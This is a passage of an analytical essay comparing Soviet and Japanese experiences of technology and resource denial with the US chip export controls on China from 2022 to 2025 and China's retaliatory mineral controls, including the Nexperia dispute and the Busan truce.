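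Podvig finds little support in the documents for the view, held by admirers of the initiative, that the Soviet Union saw it could not keep up with American technology, made concessions and eventually lost the Cold War. Soviet negotiators did not change their main positions because of the initiative, and there is no sign that they considered trading strategic missiles for limits on it. He thinks the Soviet response is unlikely to have measurably strained the economy, since most of it consisted of old projects and paper studies. There was no matching build-up, though the initiative did encourage Soviet investment in missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could defeat a shield. A gliding warhead from this work flew twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004.

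This evidence fills a large gap because earlier writing on the subject relied almost entirely on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out. It also has limits. Podvig relies mainly on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry. Such papers are good evidence of what Soviet firms proposed and what the state approved, but they are less likely to record a leader's private doubts about the Soviet system. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* presents research by Gerold Yonas, the initiative's first chief scientist, who also used Soviet archives and still believed that the programme had played some part in ending the Cold War.

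Podvig does not think the initiative was harmless. He expects that if disarmament had not begun, the two governments would have entered another round of the arms race, even if the American technology had disappointed. The Soviet Union would then have deployed its new missiles and anti-satellite weapons, making the nuclear balance less stable. The mild outcome depended partly on negotiations that the initiative had made harder.

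### Why only Japan went to war

The oil embargo gave even those Japanese leaders who preferred a settlement a reason to set a deadline, because every month of negotiation used up fuel they would need for a campaign. Technology denial creates less urgency, since a factory that cannot buy new Western machines can keep using its old ones, whereas a navy without oil stays in port. This difference also matters when writers compare chips with Japan's oil in a Taiwan crisis. Soviet planners in the 1980s had even more time, because the missile shield they feared did not exist and their own experts doubted that it would before the end of the century.

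Japan could also get the oil it lacked by going to war. The Indies had oil, and neither the Dutch, whose country Germany had occupied, nor the British could defend their Asian colonies. The Soviet Union could not have fixed its weakness in electronics by conquest, because it had trouble putting technology to use, and a captured factory would have faced the same quotas and shortages as Soviet ones.

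Moscow had to give up much less than Tokyo to compromise. To get its oil back, Japan would have had to surrender most of what it had fought for since 1937, with no assurance that the demands would end there. CoCom demanded nothing so large, although Washington sometimes tightened or loosened controls to punish or reward Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union could live under CoCom's embargo indefinitely, and it could set aside its objections to the Strategic Defense Initiative without losing territory or the ability to retaliate.

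The military odds differed even more. In December 1941 Japan had ten aircraft carriers in the Pacific to America's three, and it knew this advantage would not last. Its leaders could imagine a limited war fought far from home and ended by a bargain. No Soviet leader could expect that from a war with the United States once both countries had large nuclear arsenals. The destruction such a war would cause might be enough to explain the peace. CoCom and the Strategic Defense Initiative were also part of the same rivalry, so they are weak evidence that Moscow stayed at peace because the embargo leaked or because the missile shield was easy to counter.

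## The American chip controls of 2022 and China's drive for its own chips

At a technology conference in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for American export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the earlier policy as a "sliding scale" that kept America a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He no longer thought this was enough for advanced logic and memory chips, on which many other technologies depend, and said the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in them.

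A rival can accept a sliding scale more easily than a lead of unlimited size. Suppose the best American chip doubles in performance every two years, and Washington lets China buy chips that are two generations old. China can then always buy chips with a quarter of the best chip's performance, and those chips keep improving. If Washington instead freezes the limit at today's best chip, the chips China can buy will have a quarter of the best performance after four years and only a thirty-second after ten. The new aim also had no stopping point, because a government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to tighten its controls whenever the rival catches up a little, and the rival gains no relief by agreeing to stay behind.

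Sullivan was claiming a lead in particular technologies, which is much less than a decisive strategic advantage. But he also presented export controls as a weapon. He said Western restrictions after the invasion of Ukraine had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment, and that controls could be "a new strategic asset" for penalising adversaries and weakening their forces over time. Chinese officials had good reason to wonder what would happen to their own supplies in a war. The same speech also promoted an acquisition strategy. Congress had just passed the CHIPS Act, which provided $52 billion for American chipmaking and research. Sullivan said this was more than the Manhattan Project had cost in real terms.

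Sullivan later defended the policy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describing it as a plan to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict. Keith Lamb (2022), responding to Sullivan's remarks on the website of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, accused Washington of a Cold War mentality. Lamb is an Oxford graduate writing an opinion column, so his view is weak evidence of what China's leaders believed. Their spending and purchasing decisions are better evidence.

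### The rule of 7 October 2022

In late August, before Sullivan spoke, the government told Nvidia and its American competitor AMD that they would need licences to ship certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. On 7 October it issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered chips, the machines that make them and the people who help Chinese plants use those machines.

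BIS restricted a chip only if it reached two limits, one on data exchange and one on performance. The first was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters for AI because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. To measure performance, BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and it set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then in wide use, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992. It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence.

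The second part of the rule was meant to keep China from making such chips itself. BIS required licences for certain chipmaking machines, and for any item under its authority going to a Chinese plant that produced advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant made with a 14- or 16-nanometre process or a finer one. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. Officials would refuse licences by default unless the plant belonged to a company from the United States or certain friendly countries, whose applications they would judge case by case.

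BIS also restricted "US persons", a category that includes American companies, citizens and permanent residents. They now needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even when the equipment fell outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer, for example, needed one to service a foreign-made machine in an advanced Chinese plant. American toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese plants within days.

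BIS justified the controls by pointing to surveillance and to military uses, including nuclear weapons design, missiles and battlefield decision-making. It tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, some of which ran supercomputers that BIS believed were involved in nuclear weapons work. It also argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which goods were for forbidden uses. Jervis identified the same difficulty with weapons that look alike whether a state means to attack or defend. An accelerator, for example, can run either a shopping assistant or a missile simulation. BIS responded to the uncertainty by restricting the chips regardless of the buyer, so Chinese companies with no military customers lost access too.

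The controls on machines took effect the day BIS announced them. BIS later explained that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts. Its reasoning was sound, but a denial strategy that depends on surprise gives the other government no chance to offer concessions before the controls take effect.

### Closing the gaps, 2023–25

Nvidia soon began selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, modified versions of the A100 and its successor, the H100. The new chips exchanged data with other chips more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second. The rule did not cover them because it applied only to chips that reached the limits for both performance and data transfer speed. The H800 still scored about 15,800 on the performance test, more than three times the limit.

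A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test because it had learned that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models almost as well as controlled ones. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data. Buyers could still have linked together more, smaller chips, so BIS added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip scoring 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Three chips of 270 square millimetres, each scoring 1,600, would together match one chip at the 4,800 limit, but the new rule covered them because each has a density of about 5.93.

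BIS put somewhat weaker chips in a second tier. Exporters could ship these to China after notifying the government, provided it raised no objection within 25 days. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell outside both tiers because its performance score was just under 2,400 and its silicon die was large.

Chinese companies had also been getting chips outside China. BIS cited reports that they were buying through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to many more countries and added controls aimed at Chinese-owned operations overseas.

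By 2024 China's main way round the controls was to make its own accelerators. Huawei could design them, but it needed high-bandwidth memory, which came mainly from South Korea, and Chinese fabs needed foreign machines. On 2 December BIS restricted both. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. Some of the software allows less advanced machines to make advanced chips. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including fabs, toolmakers and investment companies.

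BIS again based its limit for memory on a density, in this case bandwidth per unit of area. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the controls applied above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which covered all the high-bandwidth memory then in production. The new rules also extended American authority over foreign-made memory and equipment. The Asia Group, a consultancy, describes this in *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) as a way of making other countries comply in practice with American strategy.

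BIS said the December rules were mainly meant to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair its development of an "indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The 2022 rule had already tried to limit advanced production in China, but BIS now described the whole industry as a target. A country that loses a supplier can normally try to make the goods itself, and the United States was trying to prevent that too. BIS also cited Chinese leaders' insistence on self-sufficiency as evidence of the threat, although the earlier controls had given those leaders another reason to insist on it.

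The last rule of the Biden years, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dealt with the rest of the world. Issued in January 2025, it set out a system for controlling where advanced chips could go. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would have required licences worldwide for certain chips and created the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Harithas (2025), in an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, traces the rule partly to the diversion of chips to China through third countries. He notes that the American government would have decided how many chips a country could import, where buyers could install them and how they had to guard them.

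On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the new Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. ClickOnDetroit's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* attributes the decision to complaints from the technology industry and other countries.

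The administration kept its controls on China. On the same day, it warned companies about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, naming some of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and of letting American chips train Chinese models. Until then, the controls had mainly restricted what China could buy or make. The warning about Ascend could also reduce China's chip sales abroad, leaving it less income to fund better chips.

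### How China responded at home

In May 2024 the Chinese government set up its third national chip investment fund, with capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), much of it from the finance ministry and the large state banks. The fund is only part of China's state funding for chips, which Legis1 puts at more than $150 billion in its account of an August 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. That report concerns older types of chip, in which China has become dominant. Cars, appliances and many weapons use these chips, which can be made without the most restricted machines.

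Progress on advanced chips has depended mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, based in Shanghai. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made using a 7-nanometre process. SMIC could not buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it used older ones with repeated exposures. A newer Huawei phone in late 2025 contained a chip made with a refined version of this process, which came closer to the 5-nanometre generation but did not match its density. TSMC had started mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018 and at 5 nanometres in 2020, so SMIC trailed by about five years each time. The real lag is probably longer, because the phones' release dates don't account for how slowly SMIC made the chips or how many it discarded.

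SMIC and others have also found ways round the controls on chip plants. Suri (2026), in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, describes "wafer bridges" that split advanced production between several facilities. BIS's rules depend partly on what each facility makes, so a company can avoid some restrictions by dividing the work.

Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator puts two processors in one package, and the company compensates for the weakness of each package by linking large numbers of them. A system it introduced in 2025 links 384 of these chips, while Nvidia's comparable system at the time linked 72 of its own. Industry analysts estimated that the Huawei system delivered more total computing power but used about four times as much electricity. China can supply this electricity more easily than most countries because it has been adding power stations quickly. In September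 2025 Huawei published a schedule for new Ascend generations in 2026, 2027 and 2028, and said it would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design. Shortages of memory or factory capacity could delay these plans.

The government has also created customers for these chips. Press reports in November 2025 described official guidance that new data centres receiving state money must use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. The following month, officials were reported to be telling chipmakers that Chinese suppliers had to provide at least half the equipment in new production lines. This lets Chinese toolmakers that could not win orders on quality alone learn from having their equipment used in a working plant.

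Lithography is harder to replace. China's established lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, has long been far behind ASML. In December 2025 news reports revealed that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The government reportedly wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even if the prototype worked, China would still have to build machines that could run day and night in a factory. In April 2026 Suri still called advanced lithography the most acute chokepoint in China's supply chain.

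Chinese developers now run many models on domestic chips, but training a model is more demanding than running one because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and faulty connections or immature software can stop the whole process. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a successor to its best-known model on Ascend chips in 2025, ran into persistent failures and went back to Nvidia for training. In January 2026 another developer, Zhipu, said it had trained an image-generating model entirely on Ascend hardware. If Zhipu's claim is right, Chinese chips can support a complete training run, but that does not show they can support the largest ones at a competitive cost.

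### What China had already planned

China was trying to build its own chip industry and rely less on imports well before the United States imposed its controls in October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national semiconductor policy to 2014, when the government created its first chip fund. The Made in China 2025 industrial plan followed a year later. It aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 per cent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025.

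The size of the third fund is poor evidence that the controls caused the spending. China launched the funds at five-year intervals, in 2014, 2019 and 2024. The first had about 139 billion yuan and the second about 204 billion. Growth at the same rate would have given the third about 300 billion, and it actually had 344 billion. Two earlier funds are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a large third fund was likely even without the controls.

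American pressure had also begun earlier. In 2018 Washington temporarily cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American suppliers, and ZTE had to suspend most of its business. Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and in 2020 stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had already kept ASML from shipping an extreme-ultraviolet machine to SMIC. In July 2022, three months before the BIS rule, analysts found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. The October controls therefore didn't produce the later 7-nanometre phone chip, though the earlier restrictions on Huawei may well have contributed to it.

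The controls had a clearer effect on demand. Before 2022 Beijing could subsidise Chinese accelerators, but Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia's, which were faster and came with software their engineers knew. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, reported that its revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than forty times that of a year earlier. Export controls contributed to this change, as did Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips and the boom in AI. But so many companies would probably not have moved to inferior chips if they could have counted on buying Nvidia's best.

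CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have clearly accelerated a long-standing drive for self-reliance. This seems right. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had previously had little reason to use them. They also made waiting riskier for Beijing, which had hoped to reduce its imports over a decade but now had to consider that the next rule might cut off anything China could not yet make.

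The CHIPS Act, too, was partly a response to American dependence on foreign factories, so China's fund and the American subsidies were not simply reactions to each other. Each country would have spent heavily to reduce its dependence on others even if it had ignored the other's actions.

### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters of the controls point to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. Harithas, writing after DeepSeek's models had startled American investors in January 2025, still found that China faced persistent bottlenecks in computing power. McGuire (2025), who had helped develop the controls at the White House, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were among the most powerful tools the United States had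 in the competition. He had an interest in defending the policy, but the Chinese people who complained of shortages did not.

DeepSeek reported training the model behind its breakthrough on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits. Its success is often taken as proof that the controls failed, but it is better evidence that the first rule had a serious gap. Scarcity may have encouraged DeepSeek's engineers to use their hardware more efficiently, but they published many of their methods, and a competitor with ten times as many chips can use them too.

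In the autumn of 2026 the strongest general-purpose AI models are still American, although Chinese companies make the leading models that anyone can download. The controls probably explain some of this gap, but American developers also have more money to spend on data centres, and some were ahead before the controls began. The controls' full effect may take years to appear, because Chinese companies have been using stockpiled chips and chips bought through loopholes. The gap between the best models is an even poorer measure of military strength than of the controls' effect, since an army may gain more from a good model in wide use than from a slightly better one that few of its units have.

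The case against the controls is that they weaken American companies while protecting their future competitors. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the excluded American goods. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. Huang went further and called the controls a failure. He had a large commercial reason to say so, since Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in its 2025 financial year, 13 per cent of its revenue. American toolmakers, which also earned a great deal there, can reasonably argue that sales in China help pay for the research that keeps them ahead, though this does not mean that every lost sale harms national security.

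Other companies stand to gain from the controls. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has argued for stricter controls and would face weaker competition if Chinese developers lacked chips. In China, Huawei, Cambricon and the domestic toolmakers gain from the restrictions that hurt Chinese AI developers. These companies would lose customers if Nvidia's best chips became freely available, so Beijing might find it hard to give up self-reliance even if Washington relaxed the controls.

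Much of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose the controls keep China several years behind for a decade, after which it has its own machines and no longer needs Western ones. If AI transforms military power during that decade, the delay could be worth a great deal to the United States. If the transformation comes later, Washington will have lost both the sales and most of its hold over Chinese industry before they mattered most. Supporters of denial therefore tend to have the strongest case if powerful AI is close. A rival that also believes it is close would have the most to fear from falling behind, and the least reason to wait while its own chip industry improves.

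Many in Washington see the gaps as a reason to tighten the controls. Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* reported in February 2026 that the chairmen of two House committees wanted stronger restrictions, as China appeared to be making the breakthroughs Washington had tried to block. In April, Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared supplying China with advanced AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

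That month members of both parties introduced a bill to tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment and bring allied restrictions, particularly Dutch and Japanese ones, into line with them. *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes the bill's aim as locking China out of the global market for advanced chipmaking. Even if such a bill never becomes law, it gives Chinese planners a reason to replace foreign machines while they can still buy parts for them.

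## China's mineral controls and the escalation of autumn 2025

On 3 July 2023 MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would soon need a licence. BIS had issued its first broad chip rule nine months earlier, and Chinese companies were still years away from replacing what it had cut off, but China could withhold minerals straight away. China already had an export control law, adopted in 2020, which according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* borrowed heavily from the American system, including its lists of controlled goods and restricted organisations.

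### Minerals as an answer to chip controls

Over the next two years MOFCOM moved from small specialist markets to materials that car factories cannot do without.

| Material | China's approximate share of world supply | Licences required from | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 98% of primary output | August 2023 | Ban on sales to the US, December 2024 |
| Germanium | 60% of refined output | August 2023 | Ban on sales to the US, December 2024 |
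| Graphite | 80% of natural graphite mined; over 90% of battery-grade material | December 2023 | Closer checks on sales to the US, December 2024 |
| Antimony | 50% of mine output | September 2024 | Ban on sales to the US, December 2024 |
| Rare earths | 70% of production; 90% of refining | April 2025 (seven elements) | Much wider controls announced, October 2025 |

A licensing rule lets officials slow trade without banning it. China's customs office recorded no exports of gallium or germanium in August 2023, the first month of licensing, and shipments resumed only as approvals came through. Outside China, the price of germanium roughly doubled by the end of 2024, and the price of antimony, which is used in flame retardants and ammunition, more than tripled during that year. Few factories stopped, because most buyers needed small amounts and could pay more or run down their stocks. After China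 banned sales to the United States, American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped, and much of that metal probably came from China originally. Smugglers were using similar means to move Nvidia's chips into China.

MOFCOM announced the graphite licences three days after BIS tightened its chip rule in October 2023. It announced the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony on 3 December 2024, one day after the American rules on memory and chipmaking machines. The website China Digital Times collected reactions to that exchange, including one from Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism. Bishop thought Beijing was partly warning Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands about the risks of joining the American controls. He doubted that the incoming Trump administration would back off, and expected Americans to see the ban as one more reason to reduce their dependence on China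 quickly.

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. They are a group of 17 metals, and small amounts of certain heavier ones let magnets stay strong when hot. Electric cars, power steering and guided missiles use such magnets. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths, according to *China's Commerce Ministry to Trump*, a news report from October 2025. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced unusually high tariffs, MOFCOM began requiring licences to export seven of the metals, and magnets made with them, to any country.

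Exports slowed immediately. Chinese customs recorded magnet exports in May at about a quarter of the previous year's level, so CSIS somewhat overstates the drop when it says China stopped exports entirely in mid-May, after the US Commerce Department's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. The shortage reached Ford's factories. According to Lipsky (2025), in *As the trade war resumes*, it arguably pushed Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate in the first place.

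Washington retaliated by requiring licences to sell China chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear bearing on national security. It also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June both governments backed down, with China agreeing to issue rare-earth licences and the United States lifting its new controls. CSIS's analysts believe that Washington also promised, at least implicitly, not to add more.

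A mineral embargo sets a deadline, as the oil embargo of 1941 did. A motor factory that cannot get new magnets has to stop when its stock runs out, often within weeks. By restricting minerals, China could therefore do serious harm during a single round of negotiations, and after June both governments knew it.

### The affiliates rule and Nexperia

The summer was quiet. A tariff truce first agreed in Geneva in May held through further talks in London, Stockholm and Madrid. On 19 September Trump and Xi spoke by phone and agreed to meet in South Korea at the end of October. Trump called the conversation very productive. Meanwhile, BIS kept adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, 23 on 12 September and 11 more on 16 September.

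In a much larger step on 29 September, BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) announced that any firm at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations would automatically face the same restrictions. The Entity List had until then bound only the organisations it named, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary under another name and buy through it. The new rule adds stakes together, so it covers a firm if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 20. Exporters had to make further checks if a listed company held a significant minority stake. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible, said his agency was closing loopholes. The US Treasury already applied a similar test in its financial sanctions.

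The rule did not name China, but Chinese companies had come to make up much of the list. BIS added about ten a year between 2014 and 2018, by CSIS's count, and 264 in 2024. The listed Chinese companies had thousands of subsidiaries.

One of these subsidiaries was Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands. It makes transistors, diodes and other basic components, not AI chips. It ships more than 110 billion of these components a year, and most cost a few cents each. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024.

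The next day, 30 September, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, took control of Nexperia's major decisions under a 1952 emergency law. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), for a year the company could not relocate parts of the business or dismiss executives without the government's permission, though normal production could continue. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) justified the intervention on the grounds that serious governance failures threatened to deprive Europe of crucial knowledge and production.

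On 7 October, in a case that company officials had brought separately, a court in Amsterdam also found fault with Nexperia. It suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also owned Wingtech, and gave an administrator almost all the voting rights. Among other things, Zhang had told Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, when it needed only about a third of that amount.

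Karremans told members of parliament that no foreign country had put pressure on him. But *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (DutchNews, 2025) describes court papers that include minutes of a June meeting at which American officials told the Dutch it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced". *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Zhang had also resisted changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as a fully Dutch company and escape the new American rule. The Dutch clearly had their own reasons to distrust him, but the American rule probably determined when they acted. Officials in Beijing saw a European government take control of a Chinese-owned company within a day of an American restriction, and they had little reason to treat the two as unrelated.

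On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese arm and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished products. Nexperia's largest plant is in Hamburg, but the company does much of its assembly in China, so chips made from German wafers could no longer leave China.

### The announcements of 9 October

Five days later the Chinese government published seven announcements at once, covering goods including rare earths, batteries and the synthetic diamonds used in chipmaking. From 8 November, exporters would need licences for five more rare-earth metals. China also blacklisted 14 foreign organisations, mostly American defence and intelligence companies and firms linked to Taiwan's defence.

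The most ambitious of the new rules covered goods made outside China. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to send certain magnets, magnet parts or sputtering targets from one foreign country to another. (A sputtering target is a slab of metal that supplies the atoms chipmakers use to coat a wafer.) The rule applied if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the product's value, so a $200 motor assembly could need a licence if it contained 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. It also covered products made abroad with Chinese refining or magnet-making technology, provided they used Chinese rare earths.

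MOFCOM would in principle refuse any licence for foreign military users. It would decide case by case on licences for materials intended for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, for making memory chips with 256 or more layers, or for AI research with potential military uses.

Much of this came from American regulations. *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025), a briefing by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, matches the Chinese provisions to American ones. China's claim to control products made with its technology resembles Washington's foreign direct product rule. The 0.1 per cent threshold is a version of the American "de minimis" rule, which covers foreign goods with more than a minimum share of American content. The notice also extended Chinese restrictions to subsidiaries at least 50 per cent owned by a company on China's control lists, ten days after BIS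 had done the same for its own list. The 14-nanometre threshold also followed the American rule of 2022.

The American rules that MOFCOM copied concentrated on advanced chips and on China, whereas MOFCOM's own rules applied to every country and to materials used in a vast range of products. But China would have had trouble enforcing them, because it cannot inspect a motor factory in Mexico, for example. The notice instead required each seller to give the next buyer a declaration of how much of the product's value came from Chinese rare earths, and MOFCOM could presumably refuse further supplies to a company that cheated. Companies would have had to keep records they had never needed before, and from those records Chinese officials would have learned a good deal about foreign supply chains.

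### Three weeks of threats

On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on critical software, and questioned whether there was any point in meeting Xi. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Dealmaking Diplomacy Grows Fragile as China Fires Back* (2025) notes that the Chinese announcement had shaken companies dealing in the affected materials, but that the wider markets reacted only to Trump's post. By 12 October Trump was telling the public not to worry, because Xi "just had a bad moment".

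MOFCOM defended its controls the same day, saying that they were not bans and that civilian buyers who followed the rules would get licences. It accused Washington of double standards, pointing out that the American control list had more than 3,000 items while its own had about 900, and that the share of American content that brought foreign-made goods under US controls could be as low as zero. It also complained that the United States had introduced a string of restrictions within 20 days of the Madrid talks.

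American officials presented the dispute as China against the rest of the world. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said China had "pointed a bazooka" at the industrial base of the free world, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 14 October the two countries began charging each other's ships new port fees. But the next day Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also said the dispute could still be eased. In Reuters' *Greer, Bessent blast China's rare earths curbs* (2025), Greer says he expects China not to implement its rules, just as the United States had not yet imposed the tariff, and Bessent suggests that the truce could be extended if China delayed them.

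Meanwhile Nexperia's customers were running out of chips. The company had warned them on 10 October that it could no longer guarantee deliveries. *Chip shortage puts German carmakers in a tight spot* (Wetzel, 2025) gives Nexperia's share of the world market for its type of component as about 40 per cent. Carmakers cannot quickly switch suppliers, because they have to test and approve replacement parts. At the end of October Honda halved production at its Canadian factory and shut its Mexican one, according to The Edge Singapore. On 29 October the European carmakers' association warned that its members might have to stop assembly lines within days.

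Honda's Canadian workers lost shifts because an American rule had put a Dutch company at risk, the Dutch government had stepped in and China had retaliated against the Dutch. Honda had no part in the disputes over the Entity List or Zhang's management, and neither the American nor the Chinese government had set out to stop car production in Ontario.

### What each side gave up at Busan

Negotiators settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur before Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. In the central exchange, by MOFCOM's account, the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for one year and China would suspend its controls of 9 October for the same period. Both would also suspend the measures in their shipping dispute, including the port fees. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and extended an earlier pause on higher ones. The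 threatened 100 per cent tariff never took effect. China agreed to drop its retaliatory tariffs.

The White House claimed considerably more in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), which listed large Chinese purchases of soybeans, an end to investigations of American chip companies and the resumption of Nexperia's exports. It also said that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would amount to removing every control imposed since 2023. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, pointed out that China had agreed only to suspend the October measures. In November MOFCOM suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but buyers still needed licences for them and for the seven rare earths it had placed under export control in April.

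The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after China had moved to restore supplies, and called the suspension a constructive step. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) also disclosed that it had been working with the Chinese to get Nexperia exempted from the American rule. The dispute inside the company continued after the truce, and the Amsterdam court later ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

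### A spiral or successful deterrence?

Andrew Capistrano argues in *US-China Misperceptions in the Race for Strategic Autonomy*, an analysis written for a Japanese research institute before the truce, that each government thought it was responding to the other. He traces the quarrel to Geneva, where the United States had promised not to raise tariffs unilaterally and China had promised not to restrict rare earths unilaterally. China took this to rule out all unilateral moves, while the Americans thought they had promised only to leave tariffs alone, so in their view the affiliates rule did not break the agreement. BIS thought its rule closed a loophole, and a government that sees its own action as routine will tend to see retaliation as aggression. This reasoning resembles the burglary argument that Jervis found in the Senate's debate on NATO.

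The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have intended to send a signal. Domino Theory, a news site, traces the crisis to an obscure rule change at BIS, where experts say the staff are more suspicious of China than Trump is. Chinese officials could not easily tell whether Trump had approved a new offensive or a specialist agency had finished some work at an awkward moment.

Each side also misread the other's resolve. Capistrano thinks some people in China expected Trump, eager for a successful summit, to look for a way out. Trump and Bessent seem to have taken MOFCOM's later assurances as a sign that the tariff threat had worked. Capistrano treats the promise of case-by-case review for chip materials as a retreat, but the notice of 9 October already contained it. MOFCOM was also calling the scope limited and offering easier licensing that day, according to CLS Fintech's *The Scope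 of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025). So if American officials believed they had frightened China into softening its rules, they were largely mistaken.

Bessent denied that China was only responding. He said it had meant to act "all along", and that in August its chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, had threatened to "unleash chaos on the global system" if the port fees went ahead. Bessent had also reportedly warned the Chinese side that the affiliates rule was coming. He had an interest in presenting events this way, but part of his account is plausible. Officials are unlikely to have drafted seven linked announcements with technical annexes in the ten days after BIS acted, so MOFCOM probably had most of them ready and chose when to release them.

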